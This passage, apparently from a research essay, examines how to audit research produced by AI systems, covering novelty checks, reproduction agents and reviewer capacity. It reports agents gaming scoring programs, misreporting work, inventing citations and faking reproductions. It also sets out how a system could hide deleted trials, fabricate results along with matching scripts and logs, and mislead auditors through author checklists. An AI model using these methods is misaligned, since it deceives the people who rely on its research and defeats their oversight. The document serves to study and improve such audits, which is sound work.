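In an experiment closer to the problem of novelty rewards, Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number, with no information about which were real. The scorer rated the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, mainly because the final model gave more citations. A novelty judge that counts references without looking them up could reward padding in the same way.

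Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that this has not been proven. The models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Proving reward hacking would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do. The study also did not test any closed commercial models.

Even checking whether a reference exists is hard. Searches of five databases agreed with Naboulsi's hand-checked labels only 46% of the time, partly because a real work can be missing from all five. An LLM with web access then re-examined the citations that the databases hadn't confirmed. It counted a wrong year as an ordinary error, but a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication, because no work has that title and those authors.

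### A perfect reproduction of an unsupported claim

Suppose the imaginary system from earlier writes a paper about a "memory gate", a small component it adds to a text classifier. The paper reports 71.0% accuracy without the gate and 73.4% with it, and concludes that the gate adds 2.4 points.

An auditor downloads the code and data, runs both versions with the saved random seeds, and gets 71.0% without the gate and 73.4% with it. The references are real, and the gate works as the paper describes. But the settings files show that the version without the gate trained for 10 passes through the data and the version with it trained for 30. The paper attributes the whole improvement to the gate, even though the experiment also changed the training length.

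At this point the claim is unsupported, but it could still be true. To find out, the auditor has to run an experiment that the system left out. Training for 30 passes without the gate gives 73.3%, so the gate added 0.1 points and the longer training added the other 2.3.

This kind of gap also occurs in work that nobody has gamed. XCIENTIST's memory method answered questions better than the original while using 64.2% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). Wang and colleagues note that they lacked tests for some of its components, so they couldn't say which changes caused the improvement.

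### What leaves no trace

In the memory gate example, the settings file gave the problem away. Now suppose that both versions trained for 30 passes, but the system tried the gate on 12 datasets and deleted the 11 where it didn't help. If the gate does nothing, and each dataset has a 5% chance of showing a gain this large by luck, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The deleted trials leave the same kind of gap as the 37 unsaved runs described earlier. Luo and colleagues could study discarded experiments only because they had made the systems log every trial. Without such a log, an auditor might suspect deleted trials from a computing bill too large for the released runs, but would find no trace of them in the files. Testing the gate on a new dataset would probably expose the claim, but that would be a replication rather than an inspection of the files.

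A result the system made up can also match every file. Suppose the system never trains the version with the gate, types 73.4% into a results file, and releases a script that builds the paper's table from that file. Running the script reproduces the table exactly. The system can also write a plausible training log, since a log is only text.

Retraining the model would test the reported accuracy, but not always decisively. If the true accuracy is 73.1% and results normally vary by half a point between runs, the auditor can't tell whether a reported 73.4% was invented or came from a lucky run. The tamper-evident logs that Navaie proposes would make both tricks much harder, but a developer has to set them up before the research begins.

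## Can a claim of novelty be tested after publication?

The method in the "target diffusion" paper had already been published by other people. The evidence for that is in their papers, so complete, tamper-evident logs of the project would not expose the problem. To test novelty, an auditor has to search outside the project, and that search can never be complete.

### Correct, new and important

Auditors often treat a result's correctness, novelty and importance as one claim, although each needs different evidence. They can check correctness by rerunning the code or checking the proof. Novelty depends on what other people had done by a certain date. Importance depends largely on what people do with the result later.

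In mathematics, a program such as Lean can settle most questions of correctness, but a theorem that passes may have been proved a century ago. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave AI systems unpublished research problems. In several cases a system solved the problem by translating a published proof, down to its terminology and notation, without citing it. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) mentions AI tools that "solved" open problems from a list associated with Paul Erdős, though mathematicians had already settled them in papers from 1961, 1966 and 1977.

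People also rediscover old results. The same paper cites a study of more than 14,000 preprints that their authors withdrew from arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. In 2.5% of cases, the reason was that the results were already in the literature.

One earlier paper can refute a claim of novelty, but no search can confirm it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that calling a result new means only that nobody found it in the literature they could reach at the time. The verdict can change when a library scans an old journal or a publisher removes a paywall. An audit that finds no earlier version of a result therefore shows only that none turned up in the collections searched, as of the date of the search.

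Refuting a claim isn't always simple either, because people have to agree that the earlier paper contains the same idea.

### Thirteen experts look for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that AI-generated research was plagiarised and to look for the source. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate novelty instead.

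The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, all new proposals on topics the experts knew well, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the code from an earlier study by Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that developers had chosen to showcase their systems: four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts gave a document a 1 if it was completely novel, a 4 if much of its method came from two or three earlier works without credit, and a 5 if its whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step.

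Whenever an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier work's authors and adjusted the score to fit their reply. They confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, including seven direct copies and five heavy borrowings. Counting the six cases in which they couldn't reach the authors raises the share to 36%. The experts rated only two of the 50 documents as completely novel.

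One of the direct copies was a showcase proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It reproduced the method of a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had read the proposal without noticing the copying, probably because their task was to judge how new and feasible it seemed.

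The 24% is a rough figure. With 50 documents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 14% to 37%. Telling people to presume plagiarism may also make them see too much of it, and in four cases the earlier work's authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The study included no human-written proposals, so we can't tell from it whether people copy less. It also used models that developers have since replaced several times.

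### Why a high novelty rating is weak evidence

Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, tested whether newer, multi-step systems do better. Six experts each rated the novelty of five research plans, one from each of five systems, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 3.57. Google Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the highest average, 4.17, and a system that repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft had the lowest, 2.17. Each system's average comes from only six ratings.

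Saraogi and colleagues take the ratings as evidence that multi-step systems can reduce plagiarism. But they acknowledge that they did not repeat the earlier search for sources or run any automated similarity check.

The newer systems may well copy less, but the ratings can't establish that, because an expert who doesn't know the earlier paper has no reason to rate a copy lower than an original. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel than human ones, yet two of the four examples released turned out to be copied or heavily borrowed. To find out, someone would have to give experts the newer systems' plans, preferably mixed with plans written by people, along with Gupta and Pruthi's instructions.

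### What a clean search is worth

Automated checks did badly even when the copying was deliberate. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and tested whether software could recognise them. Two language models each tried the task under three conditions:

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
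| Search results from Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Gupta and Pruthi gave 36 copied proposals to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers, and neither caught any of them. Because all the test proposals were copies, the test measured detection rates but not false alarms.

The detection rate of a novelty audit, d, depends on three things:

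d = c × r × j

Here c is the chance that the earlier work is in the collection, r is the chance that the search retrieves it if it is there, and j is the chance that the judge then recognises it as the same idea. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, c was close to 1 because they had taken the 480 papers from Semantic Scholar, and j was about 0.89. Dividing the overall detection rate by j gives an r of roughly 0.58 for Claude and 0.77 for GPT-4o. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the search did not find the source.

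The formula also shows that passing the audit may be weak evidence of originality. Suppose 240 of 1,000 papers copy earlier work, and an audit catches half of them and never flags an original paper. It flags 120 papers and passes 880, of which 120 are copies, so the share of copies falls only from 24% of all the papers to about 14% of those that pass. If none of the sources are in the collection, c is zero, the audit passes everything, and the share stays at 24%.

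### Earlier work that is scattered or missing

Gusev and Bernal Neira reviewed tests from 2026 and concluded that automated novelty checks miss earlier work when it is spread over several papers or absent from the index. They also describe *NovGauge*, a benchmark in which 18 models often gave the right verdict on novelty without supporting evidence. An auditor can't rely on such a verdict, since the model may have guessed.

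Liu and Zhai's benchmark tests whether ten novelty-scoring systems can detect overlap scattered across several earlier papers. They took a quarter of a paper's claims, paraphrased them and planted each in a different earlier paper. A good novelty score should then fall, because part of the paper is no longer new. The best embedding measure lowered its score for 66% of papers, and the novelty check from The AI Scientist did so for 50%, no better than chance.

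OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites its evidence, did much better. When Liu and Zhai planted all of a paper's claims across different papers, it traced 76–78% of them to the right place, and it raised no false alarms on 99 papers they had left alone. They tested it on only two topics and with small collections, so it would probably find less in the full literature. A paper whose claims come from scattered sources can also still be original, because combining known ideas can be a contribution in itself.

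A small change could also improve the measures that take fewer resources to run. Liu and Zhai's best measure missed most of the earlier papers that real reviewers had named, because it uses only the closest paper. The paper the reviewer named was typically about the eighth closest, so including the nearest 20 or so could catch more than half of these cases.

No such change helps when the source isn't in the collection. Porto built a program that translates a mathematical paper's theorems into Lean and searches for earlier versions. To test it, he collected papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because someone else had proved the result first. Twelve of the withdrawal notices named the earlier work. Porto searched for these 12 works by name in two indexes, one with 9.2 million mathematical statements and the other with about 8 million from journals going back to 1826, and found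 none. Most of the works dated from before 1991, when arXiv began. Twelve cases are too few for a general estimate of c, but they suggest that an index with millions of entries won't necessarily have good coverage of the older work that people tend to rediscover.

In one case, the program matched one of a withdrawn paper's two results to an earlier paper that the author had already credited. It missed the source that led to the withdrawal, a proof by Hardy and Littlewood from around 1928. A match can therefore be accurate but irrelevant to what the author claims as new.

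Specialised search tools improve r, though they can still miss more than half of the theorems sought. In a test with professional mathematicians, the tool from *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* listed the right theorem among its first 20 results 45% of the time, compared with 27% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search.

Even an incomplete search can remove many false claims before publication. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI to solve open problems in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. After searching the literature, the team classed 140 records as already answered there and another 116 as implied by published results. They call the remaining claims of novelty provisional until specialists have looked further. *NoveltyScope* (2026), a more recent screening tool, comes with a similar warning that its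 verdict depends on what its collection covers. It also checks at most two of a paper's claimed contributions, so it could miss an old idea presented as a third.

### The A-Lab's new materials

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. The reported total rose to 43 after some human help. The robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays, and software checks the X-ray pattern for the intended compound.

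In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products and that the few it had identified correctly were already known. Other researchers had reported three of the known ones only after the database snapshot used for the predictions was taken, so even an accurate check against that snapshot would have missed them.

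The main scientific disagreement is about how atoms are arranged. In a crystal that contains two metals, the metal atoms may alternate in a fixed order or share the same positions at random. Many of the A-Lab's targets were predicted compounds with a fixed order, and chemists already knew the random versions. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably the known, random versions.

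The A-Lab team counted a target as new if it was missing from one large database of known crystals. Leeman and colleagues object that many known compounds are missing from that database, especially those in which some atoms are arranged at random. They also argue that anyone who claims a new material should test whether known materials could explain the measurements. Gupta and Pruthi similarly asked their experts to look for an earlier source instead of judging how new the work seemed.

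The A-Lab team replied in an *Author Correction* (2026), in which Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret their original claims. They had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and say that the platform was right in 36 of its 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work. The team removed one other compound, which had been in the training data by mistake, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

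Leeman and colleagues think most of the identifications were wrong, while the A-Lab team stands by 36 of them. The two sides are much closer on novelty, because the team no longer claims that the materials were new to science. Making a compound that was absent from the platform's training data is still a useful test of the platform. But a novelty reward based on the same database check would have credited every target before the robots started any synthesis.

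### When the earlier work may be unpublished

A literature search can't find ideas that people have shared only in private. For example, a laboratory might describe its unpublished findings about an enzyme to an AI model, and the model's developer might later announce that the model made a discovery about the same enzyme.

The model may have contributed something the laboratory had not found, or it may have repeated what the laboratory told it. To tell which, an auditor would need to know what the laboratory shared and when, and whether that information could have reached the version of the model that did the work. The evidence would be in the laboratory's dated records and conversation logs, which outsiders can't normally inspect.

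A dispute in mathematics raised a similar problem in September 2026. OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and posted their own results the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Gusev and Bernal Neira don't try to settle who is right. An outside auditor could check OpenAI's conclusion only with access to the company's internal records.

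Disputes like this one may become more common as more researchers discuss unfinished work with AI systems. A novelty audit would then have to cover the material a system had been given as well as published work.

### What waiting adds

The longer a paper has been public, the more chance other people have had to recognise their own work in it. Critics of the A-Lab paper posted a first version of their re-analysis 40 days after the paper appeared, but the correction took more than two years. At 1,000 papers a week, the imaginary system would write more than 5,000 papers in 40 days and more than 100,000 in two years. The A-Lab paper also made a prominent claim in *Nature*, and most papers would never receive that much attention.

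Later audits can also search collections that didn't exist when the paper came out, but they have to exclude work published after it, or they could penalise an original paper because others imitated it. Porto's program at first classified a 2012 paper as unoriginal because it matched one from 2018. The program also matched three papers to their own entries in the index.

Some evidence disappears before an audit. arXiv deletes a paper's source files when the author withdraws it, and Porto found no source files for any of 25 papers withdrawn for duplication. Such papers are among the best test cases for novelty screening, so anyone who wants to use them has to save copies early. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest publishing a record of the original search with each result, which would let a later auditor see where the producer had looked and concentrate on the gaps.

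Waiting gives an auditor a different kind of evidence about a result's importance, because the auditor can see whether anyone used it. Citations are the easiest sign of use to count, but Liu and Zhai note that they mix novelty with impact. The "target diffusion" paper could receive many honest citations, since the method works and people who learned it there would cite it. If a developer treated those citations as proof of novelty, the renamed method would look more novel as they accumulated.

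Citations also take time to accumulate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study in which journals took an average of nine to eighteen months, depending on the field, to publish a paper after submission. Preprints shorten the delay, but other researchers still have to read the paper and do new work with it before they cite it. A low citation count after a year is therefore weak evidence that a paper doesn't matter.

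A system that writes many papers can supply its own citations. If each of the 1,000 weekly papers cites ten of the system's earlier ones, they add 10,000 citations a week, an average of ten per paper, even if nobody else reads them. A developer could exclude citations from the same system, but two systems might still cite each other. It is stronger evidence of importance when an independent group repeats the experiment or builds something that depends on the result, because that group has spent its own time and money.

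## How reliable are audits carried out by AI agents?

An AI agent can attempt most of the checks described so far, such as opening a settings file, rerunning an experiment or searching for earlier work. A developer can also run hundreds of copies at once. But an auditing agent often runs on the same kind of model as the system it audits, and it can overlook faults, report faults that don't exist, or take shortcuts of its own.

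### From a claim to a finding

The auditing agents in recent studies follow roughly the same steps. One example is the memory gate paper, which attributed 2.4 points of accuracy to a small component.

1. *Extract the claims.* The agent lists statements that the files could contradict, such as "the gate adds 2.4 points".
2. *Match each claim to code and data.* The agent looks for the script, settings and data behind each number. This step could expose the memory gate paper, because the settings files show that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.
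3. *Run what it can.* The agent works on a copy of the code and records every command and output. It often has to run a smaller experiment because the full one would take too long.
4. *Compare the outputs.* The agent checks the new numbers against the paper's, allowing for normal variation. The memory gate paper would pass this step, since a rerun gives the same two scores.
5. *Review the findings.* A second agent, a person or both open the evidence for each finding and discard any that it doesn't support.

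Audits need good records at every step. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a set of instructions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tells agents to log the exact commands and results for each claim. Agents must also label any small-scale test a "toy" so that nobody mistakes it for a full reproduction.

An auditing agent can invent a successful reproduction. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, mention a test on social science papers in which some agents lacked the materials they needed and sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper. A reviewer who saw only the final comparison would think the result had reproduced perfectly, so a check of the audit has to cover the commands the agent ran as well as its verdict.

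### An auditor that reads the whole run

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor with much better access than an outsider usually gets. The auditor reads a research agent's *trajectory*, the full record of its reasoning, commands and results, and looks for 14 kinds of violation, such as presenting a published idea as new or tuning a method on the test data.

One agent, the Analyzer, flags possible violations. It reads the record one segment at a time and keeps a notebook of the task's goals, limits and results. It then works through a list of questions about each experiment, plan, claim and use of a source, and has to cite the lines that support each suspicion. A second agent, the Verifier, accepts or rejects each suspected violation and searches the record for anything the Analyzer missed. Ordinary software checks the numbers the agents quote and keeps the audit open until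 they have covered every segment and resolved every suspected violation.

To test RIDAR, 17 AI researchers labelled the violations in 60 runs, which averaged about 800 steps. RIDAR's precision, the share of its findings that matched the experts' labels, was 87.1%. Its *recall*, the share of the experts' violations that it found, was 83.3%. Recall is like the detection rate, d, but is calculated over violations rather than papers. Both figures are approximate, because another LLM decided which findings matched, and some unmatched findings may be real violations that the experts overlooked.

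Without the Verifier's search for omissions, recall was 38.9%. When the search could add up to 30 candidates, recall rose to 83.3% and precision fell from 93.2% to 87.1%. Recall was also 28.9 points lower with GPT-5.6 Luna as the Verifier than with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore has to measure the detection rate with the models and amount of searching that its own audits will use, rather than take the rate from someone else's study.

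Siow and colleagues then ran RIDAR on 300 new runs, in which six combinations of model and agent software each attempted 50 tasks. RIDAR reported 3,964 violations in 299 of the runs, or about 13 per run. If precision and recall were the same as in the labelled runs, about 3,450 of these violations were real, and RIDAR missed roughly 700 others.

The team had deliberately made some violations easy. They told agents not to use the test files for development but left the files accessible, and they set limits on time and computing without enforcing them. In 88% of runs on MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks, the agent exploited the test cases or gamed the scoring program. Better access controls would probably have prevented many of those violations, but they would have done little to prevent the most common types, misreported work and inflated contributions, which made up 57.6%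 of all findings.

Since almost every run had a violation, a rule that rejected any paper with a finding would reject nearly all of them. A developer would need to know which violations were serious and which had raised the reward, and RIDAR's precision and recall don't measure either.

RIDAR can also send feedback while the research agent is still working. Siow and colleagues repeated 60 of the runs with live feedback, and the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. Most of the drop was in invented citations, misrepresented citations and misreported results. But the same Analyzer model gave the feedback and helped count the remaining violations, so any that it can't detect would be missing from both averages.

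The live auditor is weaker because it has no Verifier and can't see what the research agent will do next. In eight of the 60 pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the run without it. The live auditor had missed 85% of the violations that remained in those eight runs, although the later audit found them. Waiting for the full record therefore improves detection, but live feedback lets the agent correct the paper before it earns a reward.

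### When the auditor has only the public files

Outside auditors seldom have a full record of the run. They usually get a paper and whatever code and data its authors chose to release. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, an LLM that saw only the paper performed at about chance level, but public code can still reveal a lot.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent called AuditOwl to examine 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Before these were reported, a separate pass tried to refute each one, and the agent wrote a small program to test about half of them.

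Eleven machine learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings and considered only two incorrect and another ten trivial. This low error rate suggests that an agent can produce findings worth a person's time, but it doesn't measure how many faults AuditOwl missed. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it tried to trace, so it lacked some of the evidence for most papers.

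Measuring how many errors an audit misses requires papers whose errors are already known. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a benchmark of such papers on public policy. Eighteen months earlier, the first reasoning models had found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in the part of the benchmark with one error per case.

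These results make it hard to argue that AI auditors are generally too weak to find mistakes. But a 99% detection rate on the benchmark doesn't imply the same rate for gamed papers, because the benchmark uses a fixed list of error types and can't cover tricks that emerge in later training. The study's precision figures also come from an older model, so they don't measure how many false alarms accompany the 99%.

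### Why a failed rerun proves little

Before publication, Dong and colleagues audited all 36 papers in their study of STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference. Authors first filled in a checklist that gave the command behind each table or figure, the expected running time and any limits on what others could reproduce. One agent then had 30 minutes to investigate each of 133 results. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or fix anything. People approved each request before it went out.

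The agents recorded separately whether the code ran, what problems they found and whether the output matched the paper. A run counted as successful if it produced new numbers or plot data, even from a reduced experiment.

| Outcome of the check | Results | Warranted a request to the authors | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 85 | 17 | 68 |
| Succeeded | 48 | 3 | 45 |

The agents judged that 80% of the failures gave no reason to contact the authors. The most common obstacle was a lack of time or computing power, which prevented full reproduction for about half of the 133 results. In other cases, the authors had disclosed that they could share only part of the data. The three successful checks that led to a request had incomplete or mismatched outputs, so running without errors is also a poor test.

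A failed rerun is weak evidence because sound papers often fail too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers make a false claim. Reruns fail for 90% of those papers and for 60% of the other 900, so 90 papers with false claims fail along with 540 sound ones. The probability that a failed paper makes a false claim is

90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

The probability that the paper's claims are false was 10% before the rerun, and the failed rerun has barely changed it, even though reruns failed for nine out of ten papers with false claims. Knowing why a rerun failed is usually much more informative than knowing that it failed.

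*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a news article, shows how easily the two can be confused. It describes a US company's audit of the 168 papers presented as talks at the 2026 ICML, another large machine learning conference. Agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The article counts the other 58 as impossible to reproduce.

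But as 程 also points out, failure to reproduce is very different from fraud. Some repositories lacked files, others depended on incompatible software versions, and four papers used models that were no longer online. A much more damaging finding concerned a paper whose main selling point was that its method trained just 0.77% of a model's parameters. In the released model, 6.31% had been trained. The auditor could establish this by comparing the paper with the files, whether or not the full experiment ran.

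At STAI-X, the 20 requests went to ten author teams, and nine of the requests concerned a single paper. The usual problem was missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed every issue. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the issue after confirming that the missing code had been added, without fully reproducing the result. A closed issue therefore doesn't always mean that someone has verified the result.

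### What the author tells the auditor

Completed STAI-X checklists kept agents from pursuing limitations that authors had already explained. Dong and colleagues had agents audit the same ten papers with completed checklists and with blank ones, three times each. The agents asked for action on 58.1% of the results with completed checklists and 71.8% with blank ones.

Some of those extra requests were probably unnecessary, but at least one exposed a real discrepancy. Three agents had a checklist instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and all three did so without rerunning the experiments. An agent without that instruction traced the numbers back to the original data and found that the code that generated the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

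These authors had good reason to cooperate, since the conference would not publish a paper with unresolved issues. An AI system that has learned to game its reward could use the same checklist to lead auditors away from a fault. Dong and colleagues mention a test in which another AI assistant checked authors' answers to a conference checklist against their papers. Rewriting the explanations improved the assistant's judgments, even though the papers had not changed. An auditor of AI-generated research should probably use the author's directions for some checks and ignore them for others.

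The same auditor can also reach different conclusions when it repeats an audit. In the three repeat audits with completed checklists, agents requested action on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results. These totals are fairly close, but the audits may have disagreed more than the totals suggest, because each could have flagged different results. Human review corrected at least one error in the official audit, in which an agent had reported a missing calculation that a reviewer then found elsewhere in the code.

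### 2,226 papers in 19 days

A much larger experiment had less control over how each audit worked. In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, volunteers chose conference papers, ran coding agents on them and published the results in logbooks. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August, and an automated judge checked the logbooks.

According to a summary of the organisers' post by Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, with 35,908 claims in total. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Only 266 papers were reproduced in full. Missing files and small-scale tests left many other cases undecided.

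The 23% is not an estimate of how many papers are wrong. The papers had about 16 claims each, so even a low rate of false alarms per claim would affect many papers. Suppose every claim is true, auditors test each one once, and they wrongly reject 1.6% of them. If these mistakes are independent, the share of papers with at least one rejected claim is

1 − 0.984¹⁶ ≈ 23%

Authors confirmed several of the falsifications and began corrections. The confirmed problems include a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that used a different loss function from the one in the paper's theory. But the calculation shows that nobody can infer the number of bad papers from the 23% without knowing f, the false alarm rate for each claim.

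This rate is not zero, because some falsifications failed on review. Dong and colleagues describe one that the organisers withdrew. The auditor had compared the paper's running times with its own and concluded that the paper's result was wrong, but the two sets of times were in different units. Step 4 of the procedure, comparing the outputs, fails if the agent doesn't check what the numbers mean, even though it looks like the easiest step to automate.

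Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The share must be higher among papers that more than one team examined. Conflicts show a reviewer where to look. Agreement is less reassuring if the teams used the same model and copied the same mistaken assumption from the paper.

The scoring system gave auditors a reason to overstate their results. Under the rules in Hugging Face (2026), each claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a reproduction at toy scale and none for anything else. Giving equal points for confirming and refuting a claim was sensible because it favored neither answer. But an inconclusive result earned nothing, even when it was the right conclusion. Participants also didn't have to publish their agents' traces unless they wanted one of two special prizes, so the judge often had to rely on the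 logbook.

The rules also let participants replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class and still claim a full reproduction, as long as the model wasn't the paper's main contribution and they documented the change. This makes many more papers testable, but a failure on the substitute model may be only weak evidence against the original result.

In an entry to the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a benchmark for speculative decoding, a technique that makes language models generate text faster. The test was five maths problems, of which a Claude model solved three. JIghomena also gave the same model five maths problems to examine an unrelated paper about recommending AI agents. In both entries, JIghomena labels the test toy-scale and estimates a score of five points. Five maths problems can't show whether either paper's claims are true. A developer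 who rewards agents for completing audits could end up with thousands like these, because auditors can game that reward just as authors can game novelty scores.

### An auditor with an out-of-date memory

Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for research by AI agents, with AI reviewers among its judges. Its *Paper Submissions* shows that the organisers published agents' audits of the submitted code where available. One audit contains an unusually clear false alarm.

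Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284, dated 14 October 2025, names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the auditor. The submission's code called four models that OpenAI had already released, GPT-5 in August and o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in April. The agent wrongly reported that none of them existed in OpenAI's public service, marked the problem as critical and rated the submission as high risk.

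The agent described its information as correct "as of January 2025", nine months before the audit. It probably relied on what its model learned in training. A web search would have corrected the mistake in seconds.

Instead, the agent drew further conclusions from its false belief that the models were imaginary. The submission's files left the fields for OpenAI passwords blank, which the agent recognised as normal for released code. But because it thought the models were imaginary, it also took the blank fields as a sign that the experiments might have run on private equipment that nobody else could use. It then advised reviewers to ask the authors whether the model names were typos. The false belief affected the summary, the list of problems, the overall judgment and the recommended questions.

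Other parts of the audit may still have been useful. The agent reported that the results were on an external website and that the submission lacked the code to calculate its main statistics. Both are legitimate reasons to ask for more material, and they might have justified a cautious rating without the mistake. It is safer for a developer to check the evidence for each finding separately, because discarding the whole audit would lose these two findings and using only the final rating would hide the false alarm.

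This mistake is especially worrying for audits of novel research. An auditor with outdated knowledge is most likely to reject new models, new datasets and recent results, and original work tends to use all three. The auditor would therefore wrongly flag the papers that a novelty reward is meant to encourage more often than other papers.

### Mistakes that author and auditor share

The audit of submission 284 produced a false alarm because the auditor lacked a fact that the authors knew. If an author and an auditor lack the same fact, the auditor will probably miss a fault. For example, if neither connects "target diffusion" with label smoothing, the author may present the method as new in good faith, and the auditor will find nothing wrong.

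An auditor may also be too generous to work that resembles its own. Siow and colleagues used different models for the Analyzer and the Verifier because earlier research had found that LLM evaluators favour their own text. A developer could likewise use different models for the author and the auditor. This should reduce favouritism, but the two models may still have many of the same gaps in their knowledge, since models from different companies learn from many of the same books, papers and websites.

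Shared mistakes put a ceiling on what repeated audits can achieve. Let b be the share of gamed papers whose faults no auditor of a given kind can recognise, and let p be the chance that one audit catches any other gamed paper. If n audits are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one catches a gamed paper is

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose b is 0.4 and p is 0.5. One audit catches 30% of gamed papers, the same as in the earlier example with independent audits. But three audits catch about 53%, compared with 66% if they were independent, and five catch 58%, compared with 83%. No number of audits can catch more than 60%. A developer who looked only at disagreements between auditors would not notice this limit, because the auditors would all pass the same gamed papers.

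Self-review can make the problem much worse. If a system's drafts contain 100 faults and its model can recognise 60 of them, the system corrects those 60, and an auditor running on the same model then finds none of the remaining 40. The developer sees a clean audit, yet a test on typical unrevised drafts would show the auditor detecting 60% of faults.

This is a reason to measure detection on finished papers that have been through the author's own checks, and to be cautious about benchmark scores, including the 99% that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report, when the auditor and the author are similar models. The score shows which faults the auditor can recognise, but the author may have already removed those faults.

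Some checks depend much less on what the auditor remembers or finds plausible. Looking up a model's name in a current list would have shown that the supposed error in submission 284 was not an error. Training both versions in the memory gate paper for the same time would show that the paper's claim is false, even if every available model rated the original explanation as convincing.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, Claude Code and Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of code to a different software library. The agents worked fast when people had specified the task clearly, but they were unreliable judges of whether the resulting science was right.

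In another of these projects, a team rebuilt STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic material belong in a genome. They tested the new version by running it and the original on 10,000 short yeast sequences, and the results agreed more than 99.8% of the time. This check worked well because the team could compare results with the original program's instead of relying on a model's opinion. Research that claims to be new often has no original to compare against, so someone has to decide what a correct result would look like before an agent can test for it.

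## Can human reviewers keep up with the volume of AI research?

AI auditors still need people to guide and check them, and those people have limited time. Suppose the developer of the system that writes 1,000 papers a week has 50 reviewers, each of whom gives ten hours a week, and a careful audit takes six hours. Together they can audit

(50 × 10) / 6 ≈ 83 papers a week

The *audit rate*, written a, is the share of outputs audited, here 8.3%. The other 917 papers each week go unread, or nearly 48,000 a year. Auditing every paper would take 600 reviewers.

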